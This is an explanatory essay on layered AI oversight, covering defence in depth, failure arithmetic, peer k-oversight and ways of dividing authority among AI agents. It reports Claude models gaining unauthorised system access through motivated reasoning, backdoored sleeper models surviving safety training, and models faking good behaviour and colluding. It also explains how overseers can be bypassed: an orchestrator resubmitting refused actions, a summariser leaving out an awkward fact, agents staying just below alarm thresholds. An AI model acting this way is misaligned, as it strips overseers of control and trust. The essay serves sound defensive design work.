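# Layered AI oversight in which no single component has the final say

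## What it means to give no single component the final say

Layered AI oversight surrounds an AI system with several safeguards, each of which may fail, so that harm gets through only when every safeguard that should have stopped it fails on the same occasion. These fallible safeguards include AI models that judge other models, any of which may be wrong, under an attacker's control, or disloyal to the people who run it.

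Banks already work this way. They train tellers to be honest and careful, but don't rely on that alone to protect their money. *The AI Safety Paradox*, by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on the governance of technology, describes a teller who follows every rule while serving a seemingly harmless customer, yet unknowingly helps a fraud too large to see from the counter. The fraud comes to light through the bank's other checks, because the pattern of transactions is unusual, a payment exceeds a limit, and an audit flags the account.

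An AI model is in much the same position, since it handles one request at a time and has no information about how its answer will be used. One agent may refuse to handle sensitive data while another, given a task that looks harmless, supplies the workaround. CIP goes further and argues that work on making models ethical can do harm, because developers who see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code then skip the ordinary security controls. That is plausible, though the essay gives no evidence of how often it happens. Banks still train their tellers, so the safer lesson is that a well-behaved model is one safeguard among several.

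A layer is any safeguard that can stop or limit harm when others have failed, such as a model's training, a spending cap or an outside audit. An overseer is a layer that judges, and it may be a person, an AI model or an ordinary program. The bank's fraud alarm is an overseer, but the vault door is only a layer because it judges nothing. A final judge is a component whose verdict settles an outcome because nothing else can reverse or block it. Being a final judge depends little on rank. A junior administrator whose password switches off the alarm, the limit and the audit log is a final judge, and so is an AI model whose approval releases a payment that nobody can recall.

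A system in which no component has the final say can still make decisions and act on them, for example by sending payments. The usual requirement is that no single component's approval should be enough to permanently allow a dangerous action, though one component's objection may well be enough to hold it up.

### Where the idea comes from

Defence in depth means relying on several layers instead of a single one that must not fail. The term was originally military. An army that defends in depth places forces and fortifications well behind the front line as well as along it. It yields ground so that the attack loses momentum as it spreads over a larger area, which delays the attacker and gains time for a counter-attack. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army drew the German offensive into several prepared lines, which the Germans never fully penetrated, and then counter-attacked.

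Nuclear engineers use the phrase "defense in depth" for protection against breakdowns and mistakes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as multiple independent and redundant layers of protection and response. Under the commission's 1980 fire rules, a plant must prevent fires, detect, control and extinguish those that start anyway, and ensure that a fire nobody puts out promptly cannot prevent the reactor's safe shutdown. Each duty is there in case the one before it fails. In its guidance on changes to a plant, the commission also tells operators to keep the barriers independent of one another and look for any new common cause, advice that AI designers have been slower to take up. A common cause is one condition that makes several layers fail together, such as a flood in a room that houses both a pump and its spare. For AI overseers, it might be the training data they share.

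In computer security, the opponent is once again someone who thinks. The US National Security Agency developed defence in depth as an approach to protecting information, and practitioners now sort the layers into physical controls (fences, guards), technical controls (encryption, authentication) and administrative controls (policies and procedures). Unlike a fire in the nuclear case, a thinking opponent can search for the weakest layer. This difference matters a good deal for AI oversight, which has to cope with both honest error, which behaves somewhat like fire, and adaptive attackers, human or AI, who change their approach in response to the defences.

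Most people now picture layered defences using a model that James Reason of the University of Manchester published in 1990. Reason likened an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese stood one behind another. Every slice has holes that keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when the holes momentarily line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts that lead directly to an accident. Others are latent failures, which may have no effect for months. For example, a pharmacy that stores two drugs in similar packaging side by side has a latent failure, which does no damage until a hurried nurse picks up the wrong box. Critics complain that people apply the model too broadly and with too little support from other methods. It is better for explaining an accident afterwards than for estimating, when designing a system, how often the holes will line up.

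An AI case from the summer of 2026 was a joint failure, in which all the layers meant to stop a harm failed on the same occasion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards to evaluate what they could do. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. The models' own training should then have held them back, but Anthropic found motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The safeguards had been removed for a good reason, but the safety of the exercise then depended on a setting that somebody had got wrong. The number of layers in a system's design can therefore overstate how many are in place on a given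 day.

### The multiplication argument

The basic case for layers is a piece of arithmetic, which Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, set out with round numbers. Suppose that safety depends on a single technique, and that it fails 1% of the time. The chance of a safety failure is then 1%. Now replace it with ten techniques that are each ten times worse, failing 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, and if harm requires all ten to fail at once, the chance of joint failure is

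0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Ten poor safeguards beat one good one by a factor of a hundred million. Even two of them, at 0.1 × 0.1, already equal it.

But if the ten techniques always fail together, the chance that they all fail is 10%, the same as for any one of them, and the nine extra layers add no protection. The designer would have done better with the single technique that has a 1% chance of failing.

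Real systems fall somewhere in between, and the exact rule for that case is

P(all fail) = P(1st fails) × P(2nd fails, given that the 1st failed) × P(3rd fails, given that the first two failed) × …

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If the second fails in half the cases where the first has failed, both fail together 5% of the time. The useful measure of a layer is therefore how it performs on cases the other layers have missed, and its average performance is a poor guide to that.

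Even a rare shared cause of failure can make joint failure far more likely than multiplying the individual failure rates would suggest. Suppose some shared condition defeats all ten techniques on one occasion in a thousand, and they otherwise fail independently. Joint failure then happens about once in a thousand occasions, ten million times as often as the independent figure of one in ten billion. Adding more layers of the same kind would hardly reduce this risk, because nearly all of it comes from the shared condition. The ten techniques together are still ten times safer than the single technique that fails 1% of the time, so layering can be well worth having even when the independent figure is far too low. In this example, it loses its advantage over the single technique once the shared condition occurs on about one occasion in a hundred.

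Dung and Mai's second premise, which is easier to overlook, is that each technique is meant to be sufficient by itself. But a spending cap does nothing to prevent a leak of private data, and filtering a model's answers doesn't stop someone from stealing the model. A developer with ten safeguards may have only two or three that protect against any particular harm, and the exponent should be that smaller number. As for the independence premise, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively found that many share the same ways of failing. With AI overseers, researchers can also measure this overlap directly by giving them the same cases.

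### Four arrangements under one name

People use "layered oversight" for at least four arrangements. The multiplication argument, in its simple form, applies only to barriers in series, where a harmful action must get past every layer. The bank's transaction limit, alarm and audit are barriers in series as long as the audit comes in time to recover the money.

In a voting system, several overseers judge the same question and a rule combines their answers. Suppose that three overseers each miss one harmful action in ten, independently. If they act as barriers in series, where any one can block an action, they let through 0.1³, or 0.1%, of harmful actions. Under a majority vote, a harmful action gets through whenever at least two of the three miss it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, 28 times as often. A designer may still prefer the vote because it prevents one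 oversensitive overseer from halting all work. The program that counts the votes also needs oversight, since it can unintentionally end up with the final say.

In a third arrangement, separated roles, nothing has to be judged twice. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it, and a bank teller has no key to the vault. The limits on what each participant can do provide the protection, and they work even when nobody notices a problem. CIP recommends that developers separate AI agents by function in the same way, and that they give an agent that browses the web only some of the powers of a full web browser.

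The remaining arrangement relies on incentives. An auditor who earns the same for signing as for checking thoroughly will tend, over the years, to sign without checking. If the bank occasionally plants a false entry and pays well for its discovery, thorough checking becomes more profitable. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. It isn't necessarily good. In an office where everybody signs unread and a lone conscientious auditor would only lose time, carelessness is an equilibrium too. Designs that aim for a stable state in which honest checking pays are sometimes called "equilibrium-style" oversight, a label that covers several lines of work and has no single founder.

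Most serious proposals mix these arrangements, as banks do. Problems arise when a designer treats evidence for one arrangement as evidence for another. Five voting copies of one model may look like five barriers but behave like a single overseer, because they share the same blind spots. Requiring two people to approve a payment adds little if the second approver's promotion depends on the first approver.

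### The case for one trusted system

An older and simpler aim is to build one system good enough to rely on. Dung and Mai call this search for a single extremely dependable technique the "unitary model of AI safety", and it has more merit than advocates of layered oversight tend to admit.

A single system has fewer parts that can break than a layered one, because every safeguard adds a part. A monitor that reads all of a model's work is one more program an intruder can compromise, and a monitor that can pause that work will sometimes pause the wrong thing. With a single system, all the available skill and money can go into verifying it, whereas ten layers need ten examinations and then an analysis of how they interact. Ten layers form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and the layers in any of these groups might share a cause of failure.

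The two claims also differ in how easy they are to test. If a system failed at least 1% of the time, it would have at most about a 5% chance of getting through 300 realistic, independent trials without a failure, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing a rate of one in ten billion the same way would take about thirty billion trials. The figure for layers rests on the assumption that the layers fail independently, which nobody can confirm by watching the whole system run.

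Some researchers pursue the unitary aim through design. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. If it worked, other layers would have much less misconduct to catch.

Dung and Mai argue that no single technique offers the level of safety that catastrophic risks require. They cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". They add that even better methods will remain fallible, because people write the safety code and physical devices run it, and both can fail. Even a mathematical proof of safety may not rule out every catastrophe, because its definition of safety may be too narrow.

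In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to behave badly when it saw a hidden trigger, then applied three standard kinds of safety training: learning from human ratings, fine-tuning on harmless examples, and training against adversarial prompts. The bad behaviour could survive all three together. This is evidence against trusting any one of the methods, and just as much against assuming that three methods of the same general kind make three separate layers.

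The deeper problem with relying on one trustworthy system is verifying that it is trustworthy. Somebody has to certify it, and if there is no other safeguard, the certifier has the final say. A mistake in the certification may go unnoticed until the harm is done. With layers, a failure in one often leaves a trace in another while there is still time to act. This seems to me a stronger reason for preferring layers than the argument from multiplying their failure rates, because it holds even when those rates are unknown.

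The two aims are compatible in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other systems. That would make it a layer, and improving any layer lowers the risk of the whole system. A reliable result also does not always require a reliable component. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they do not trust.

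### Which laboratories have adopted the principle

OpenAI is the most explicit about layering its safeguards, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. When its staff begin to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. On public release, it adds protection against misuse at scale.

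OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement from the period of its o1 model, already lists defence in depth among five core principles and says it follows the example of aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. It says all of the defences "would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". This holds for barriers in series that each cover the harm in question, but listing safeguards does not establish that they meet those conditions.

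Experience has since led the company further in the same direction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused internal use of a long-running model after unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, then rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company relied on three kinds of protection: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. These at least work in different ways, since a network block does not depend on the model having good intentions or on a monitor judging those intentions correctly.

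Anthropic promised a "multi-layered defense-in-depth architecture" in its earlier, non-binding plans for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, describes layered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, bounties for people who find flaws, and security controls. The company adds that it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". In a June 2026 plan, Google DeepMind assumes that some of its own AI agents will go rogue and relies on monitoring and access control, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself*.

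Anthropic's policy also applies the principle to people. For AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that all developers restrict their own staff's ability to get around the rules on using the models, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally.

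## Dividing authority over decisions

Anthropic recommends that even a chief executive should be unable to get around the rules on the most capable models. Applying this to every decision in a company would be unworkable, because divided authority takes time and most mistakes are easy to correct. So a designer starts with a short list of outcomes that must never depend on one person's or system's judgment. For a bank that runs AI agents, the list might include a large irreversible payment, a leak of customer records and the deletion of backups. It should also include switching off the monitoring, because otherwise whoever holds the password would have the final say.

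Next, the designer traces every sequence of decisions that leads to each outcome and notes who could have stopped it. The best way to do this is to check who has permission to do what. Suppose a bank has one AI agent that drafts payments, another that checks them and a clerk who releases them, and any of the three can refuse. A fraudulent payment then has to get past all three. But if a database administrator can write directly into the queue of released payments, only the administrator can stop a fraudulent payment made that way. An attacker will look for that route, so the bank's protection depends on the administrator alone, however many approvals the ordinary route requires.

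### Counting who could have prevented a harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) turns this idea into an exact count. It describes a decision process as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. At each decision point, one agent chooses which arrow to follow. The process stops at a point with no outgoing arrows, and some of these end points are harmful.

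An agent's strategy fixes its choice at every point it controls. The strategy avoids harm from a given point if, while the agent follows it, nothing the other agents do can lead from that point to a harmful end. A process has peer k-oversight if, on every path from a start to a harmful end, at least k agents each had such a strategy at some point. Each of those agents could have prevented the harm alone. With the administrator's shortcut, the bank's payment process has only one-oversight.

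Mohsen and Naumov illustrate the idea with factories on the shores of three lakes. Each factory has one load of pollutant and must dump it into one of the two lakes it borders. If the fish in any lake die, that counts as harm.

| Factories | Lakes they border |
|---|---|
| F1 and F4 | A and B |
| F2 and F5 | B and C |
| F3 and F6 | A and C |

At first there are only three factories, F1, F2 and F3, and two loads of waste are enough to kill the fish in a lake. If all three factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee safety, because whatever one does, the other two can both dump into the lake they share.

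Taking turns helps a little. With the order F1, F2, F3 there are eight possible sequences, and six of them kill fish. In two of those six, F3 could have prevented the harm by choosing the other lake. In the remaining four, none of the three could have. For example, if F1 uses lake A and F2 uses lake C, F3 must ruin one or the other. F2 chooses badly in that case, but a better choice would not guarantee safety, because F3 could still do damage afterwards.

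If a single owner controls F2 and F3, then whatever F1 does, the owner can put one load into each of the other two lakes. This gives the process one-oversight, but no division of control gives it two-oversight. The example shows that dividing authority more finely is not always safer, because the finest division here leaves nobody able to stop the harm.

The larger example adds F4, F5 and F6, which act after the first three. A lake's fish now die only if all four factories on its shore dump into it. If one AI agent controls F1 to F3 and another controls F4 to F6, the agent that goes first can put one load into each lake. Only two of the remaining factories border any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads. The other agent can also put one load into each lake, with the same result. Each agent can therefore keep all the fish alive even if the other turns rogue and tries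 to do as much harm as possible, so the process has two-oversight.

In general, k-oversight protects against up to k − 1 rogue agents, even if they work together, as long as the others use their power. Mohsen and Naumov relate it to separation of duty, the rule in information security that different people must carry out the crucial steps of a process.

### How many agents a process needs

More agents do not by themselves give more oversight. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents achieves it too. They also give an algorithm that finds such a division or establishes that none exists. For a process without loops, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Give every harmful end point an index of 0 and every safe one an index of infinity, then work backwards:

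index of a point = the smaller of (a) the highest index among the points that can come next, and (b) 1 + the lowest index among them.

The index of the starting point is the largest k that any division of control can reach, because a single move lowers the index by at most one and every decision point offers at least one move that doesn't lower it. The designer can give all the points with index 1 to one agent, all those with index 2 to another, and so on up to k. A path to harm has to step down through each level, and at each step a different agent could have declined the move.

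The three factories have a starting index of 1, so no arrangement gives them two-oversight. The six factories have an index of 3, so they can do better than the two-agent division. When the last factory faces a lake that already holds three loads, it can choose between harm (0) and safety (infinity), which gives an index of 1. The factory that could have kept the third load out of that lake had an index of 2. Earlier still, someone could have made harm impossible by spreading the first three loads evenly, which gives an index of 3.

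One way to reach three-oversight is to have one agent control F1 to F3 and a separate agent control each of F4, F5 and F6. If two of the first three loads end up in the same lake, exactly two of the later factories border that lake, and either can save it by dumping elsewhere. Three agents are enough if control can depend on circumstances, so that, for example, different agents control F5 depending on which lake is in danger. Real organisations may well prefer a fourth agent to such rules.

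The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. Drawing the graph is the bigger difficulty. Six either-or decisions produce 64 end points when drawn as a tree, and thirty produce more than a billion. Merging equivalent points shrinks the graph a great deal, but nobody can draw every action open to an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. In practice, a designer draws a coarse graph of permissions and approvals. The algorithm's result is only as accurate as that graph, so forgetting an administrator account changes the result.

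### What the count leaves out

Peer k-oversight measures the ability to prevent harm, but an agent may lack the knowledge it needs to use that ability. This hardly matters in the two-agent division of the six factories, because each agent can spread its own loads evenly without looking at what the other has done. In the four-agent division, the agent at F4 has to know which lake already holds two loads. If it gets a false report, it may add the third load to that lake. Two designs with good scores can differ greatly in how much accurate information they need, and the one with the higher score may be more likely to fail when information is wrong.

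The count also doesn't measure whether agents are willing to intervene. If two agents each rely on the other to watch for harm, they can together kill the fish even though the process has two-oversight throughout.

For AI overseers, the most serious gap is that two copies of one model count as two agents, even though they share blind spots. Protection against one rogue agent helps little when the same fault makes both go wrong. A cautious designer would count distinct models, or perhaps distinct suppliers, rather than agents.

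Another problem is that the score is inflated in systems where agents can refuse to do anything, which the factories cannot. A payments agent that never pays anybody avoids every fraud, so by the formal definition it could have prevented any later fraud, even one it had no means of recognising. One remedy is to count a complete halt to legitimate work as a harmful end point, so that only strategies that let the bank function count as prevention.

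The rule for combining decisions also matters. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents voting simultaneously, by majority rule, on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat, so no agent had the power that k-oversight counts. If each agent had held a veto, all three would have had that power. Mohsen and Naumov also suggest, as future work, requiring a higher k for graver harms. A designer can already do this by setting k for each outcome, for example by requiring two-oversight for large payments and three-oversight for switching off the monitoring.

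### Dividing a task by role

A designer must also decide what kind of work each agent does. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) divides any large, consequential task into four roles. AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise one another's plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents execute the chosen plan in small steps, competing on reliability, cost and speed. Other specialised systems oversee the work by checking budgets, milestones and compliance with the law, and report to people, who can revise the plan.

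Dividing authority is attractive because highly capable AI can do most of the work without any one system holding all the power. Drexler points out that human organisations already accomplish superhuman things this way, and argues that neither the parts nor the whole need be a single superintelligent agent. The approach depends on the parts not colluding, which he thinks a designer can arrange. His argument relies on analogy and elementary game theory, without experimental evidence.

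The four roles may give less protection, as measured by peer oversight, than their number suggests. An overseer that can only report cannot prevent anything by itself. Executors and proposers compete for work, so if one refuses to contribute to a dangerous plan, another may do so instead. If the people who choose the plan also receive the overseers' reports, protection depends on them alone. If an overseer can stop a plan and the choosers cannot overrule it, the process has two-oversight, but a faulty overseer can then hold up a good plan.

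Some recent proposals borrow more directly from constitutional government. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) suggests having separate AI agents make the rules, interpret them and carry out tasks, so that no single agent controls the whole system. Agents would also rate one another's compliance, and those with poor ratings would have less influence. The proposal is deliberately abstract and so far untested. It also lets agents propose changes to the rules that bind them, which creates a new risk that a group of agents could relax a rule before breaking it. Designers who use the scheme should therefore require several independent approvals for rule changes.

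Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, says an agent has a "Logic Monopoly" when it plans a task, carries it out and evaluates its own work. Ruan would replace this with three separate branches for legislation, execution and adjudication. An independent check would come before any result is released and before any irreversible action. This is the right time for it, because a review held after the harm is done can only assign blame.

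Ruan puts the rules in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter once they are in force, so a mistake in the rules could be hard to correct. Disputes go up to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs on such programs, and if nothing can reverse its rulings, it has the final say. Ruan's working paper also promotes a platform and a token belonging to the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, and its case study of cross-border payments illustrates the design without testing it.

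### Final judges that nobody appointed

Even carefully divided authority tends to collect again in components that nobody thinks of as overseers. The most common is probably the orchestrator, a program or AI model that assigns tasks to other agents and passes their results along. It often controls which overseer sees which case and what happens after a refusal. If it can skip reviews it considers unnecessary, it is the only overseer in the cases it skips. If it can resubmit a refused action until an overseer approves, even good overseers lose much of their value. For example, an overseer with an independent 10% chance of approving a harmful action on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of approving it at least once in ten attempts.

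A small programming choice in the component that tallies votes can decide the outcome. If five overseers vote on a payment and two fail to answer in time, the program might count their silence as consent. It might also search each reply for the word "approve" and find it in "I cannot approve this". One sensible precaution is to have each overseer sign its approval cryptographically and have the system that makes the payment check the signatures itself. A faulty tally could then lose approvals, which would delay the work, but it could not invent them. This gives the signature check power over the outcome, but it is a short program with one job, so two teams can write it separately and the payment can require both versions to agree.

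Summaries are harder to deal with. A manager who approves an AI agent's work usually reads a summary of it, which another model may well have written. The manager can still refuse, so the amount of peer oversight is formally unchanged, but the model that decides what goes into the summary effectively makes the choice. It can do this without lying, just by leaving out one awkward fact. Bisconti and colleagues warn that a biased summary can become a shared belief as agents pass it round a network, and that people who are nominally "in the loop" may have authority that is "delayed, indirect, and partial".

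The best protection is to attach the approval to the action rather than to its description. On a payment screen, the amount and recipient should come straight from the payment system, with the model's explanation beside them. For longer pieces of work, the manager can read the full record of a few randomly chosen cases, or ask a different model to write the case against approval. All of this takes up time that the summary was supposed to save the manager.

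A designer can look for hidden judges by assuming that one component is hostile and the rest work as intended, then checking whether any outcome on the list could occur. The designer has to repeat this check for every component, including the orchestrator, the tally, the summariser, the log store and the account that sets everybody's permissions. Unlike the formal count, the check also reveals components that control no decisions but supply the facts on which others decide.

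### The 2026 dispute over the last word

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep the final say over very capable AI. On 14 September, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page document aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). A code like this can be a valuable layer of oversight, but only if it shapes what the models do and someone outside the models can tell whether it does.

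The following month Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged people to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described similar resignation in an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory, who did not want AI to rule humanity but could see no other option after superintelligence.

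On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the machine is safer, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often spoken in favour of human control.

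Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), also quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

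Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Castro noted, however, that Amodei did point to other essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit.

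The claim about Anthropic's employees rests on anonymous sources, while Amodei's own remarks are on the record. Mills quoted him as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also as saying that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. He was mostly arguing for delegating particular decisions. He came closest to describing government by AI in a 2024 essay, where he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from people's own.

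His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but completing many tasks can add up to a great deal of power. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei himself treats AI that builds its own successors as a case for limits and meaningful human supervision. His rivals' phrase "human control" is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which human. An executive whose decisions nobody can block or reverse has the final say, just as a machine would in the same position. Even with good safety statistics, outside authority is still needed. A fleet of self-driving cars may well be safer than human drivers, but somebody other than its manufacturer should still be able to take it off the road.

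## Choosing layers that fail for different reasons

Dividing authority protects a bank only if the people and programs that hold it do not fail together. So before adding a layer, a designer should ask what would make it fail, and whether the same conditions would make the existing layers fail too.

Suppose the bank uses an AI model to read invoices. The model fails when a forged invoice is convincing. A daily payment limit works regardless of what is on the invoice, but fails against a thief who patiently takes small sums. A phone call to the supplier catches both the forgery and the small thefts, unless somebody has changed the number on file. To get past all three, a thief has to forge well, steal slowly and tamper with the contact list. A second AI model reading the same invoices would probably add less than the limit or the phone call, even if it were more accurate than either.

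### Seven alignment techniques and what defeats them

The seven alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compared in this way are all meant to make an AI model itself behave well:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following principles that people have written down.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
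- Debate: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with, say, dishonesty, and alter them.
- Scientist AI: Bengio and colleagues' proposed system that answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can solve, the systems learn from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

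They then chose seven conditions that might defeat many techniques at once. One is that developers will not accept the safety tax, which is the money, speed or capability they lose by using a safeguard. Another is "emergent misalignment", which Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated by training models to write insecure code and finding that the models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code.

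| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay a high safety tax | holds | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |
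| AI systems collude | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Training generalises in dangerous ways | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all cheap, and all three fail under five of the seven conditions. The only difference is that collusion between AI systems can defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training but not human feedback, because its ratings come from people. Human feedback works wherever the other two do, so according to this table, adding either one to human feedback gives a developer no new protection. Dung and Mai argue that the three fail together because they all adjust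 a model that has already learned most of its abilities and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but have a high safety tax. For the foreseeable future, a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than models trained in the usual way, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai doubt that private laboratories will accept these drawbacks while they fear falling behind, but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

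They single out debate and representation engineering as a promising pair at moderate cost. Representation engineering could miss a model that fakes good behaviour, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering holds up under four conditions that defeat debate, and only dangerous generalisation defeats both.

The pair is less safe than this suggests, because only one of the two techniques works under most of these conditions, and the conditions can occur together. If models both fake good behaviour and collude, the collusion defeats debate and the faking defeats representation engineering. That combination seems fairly likely, since a model that hides its aims may have good reason to cooperate with others that share them. A developer may also decide that debate is too expensive, which would leave only representation engineering. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model whose training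 included debate.

Dung and Mai based the entries on their own judgement, and they call the analysis exploratory. "Fails" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, which could be anything from a small risk to near certainty. Some entries are questionable. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it in the table as safe from both.

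The comparison leaves out monitoring, safety tests and limits on access, which is a larger limitation for anyone designing oversight. A bank that rents a model from a laboratory cannot choose how the laboratory trains it, so these are most of the layers the bank controls. The bank can still use the method by drawing up its own table, with its layers as columns and the conditions it fears as rows. If every layer in a row fails, the bank needs another layer that works under that condition. It should also check pairs of conditions that are likely to occur together.

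### Layers of different kinds

A designer can also start from layers that work by different means. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents working together. Making each agent safe would then not be enough, so they propose four such layers for markets in which AI agents hire one another.

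Market design sets the rules under which agents deal with one another. Each agent has an identity traceable to a legal owner, puts down a deposit that it forfeits for malicious or negligent conduct, and can use only the tools its registered role requires. This layer also insulates the market from the outside world and uses circuit breakers to halt runaway activity. Baseline agent safety is a condition of entry. An agent must resist manipulation, and authorised overseers must be able to stop it. Monitoring looks for dangers that tests of single agents would miss, such as a group of agents quietly gathering computing power. Regulation works from outside the market, through legal liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power any one group can acquire.

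These layers have different weaknesses. Certifying agents individually does little to prevent harm they cause together, but monitoring might reveal it. Agents may learn to keep their activity just below the level that sets off an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues want those levels kept secret. Even if monitoring fails, liability gives an agent's owner a reason to be careful.

Tomašev and colleagues say the framework would be robust enough if the failure modes of its components were "largely uncorrelated". They do not show that this condition holds, and many of the measures do not yet exist in finished form. One possible common cause of failure is the market's record of who did what. Monitors would search it for suspicious patterns, investigators would use it to reconstruct accidents, and courts and insurers would need it to assign blame, so a false record could weaken several layers at once.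 Tomašev and colleagues ask for a tamper-proof log, and warn that powerful people or the AI agents themselves might take control of the central infrastructure.

The other possible common cause of failure is AI judgement. In the proposal, AI judges decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, AI overseers decide whether it loses its deposit, and AI tools help people monitor the market. If all of these ran on one underlying model, a single blind spot could affect every decision. A designer who has sorted layers into kinds should also list what each layer relies on, including its data, models and the people who can change its settings.

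### Independently written programs that failed together

Another approach is to have separate teams build the same layer and hope that they make different mistakes. Engineers tried this with ordinary software decades ago and called it N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer.

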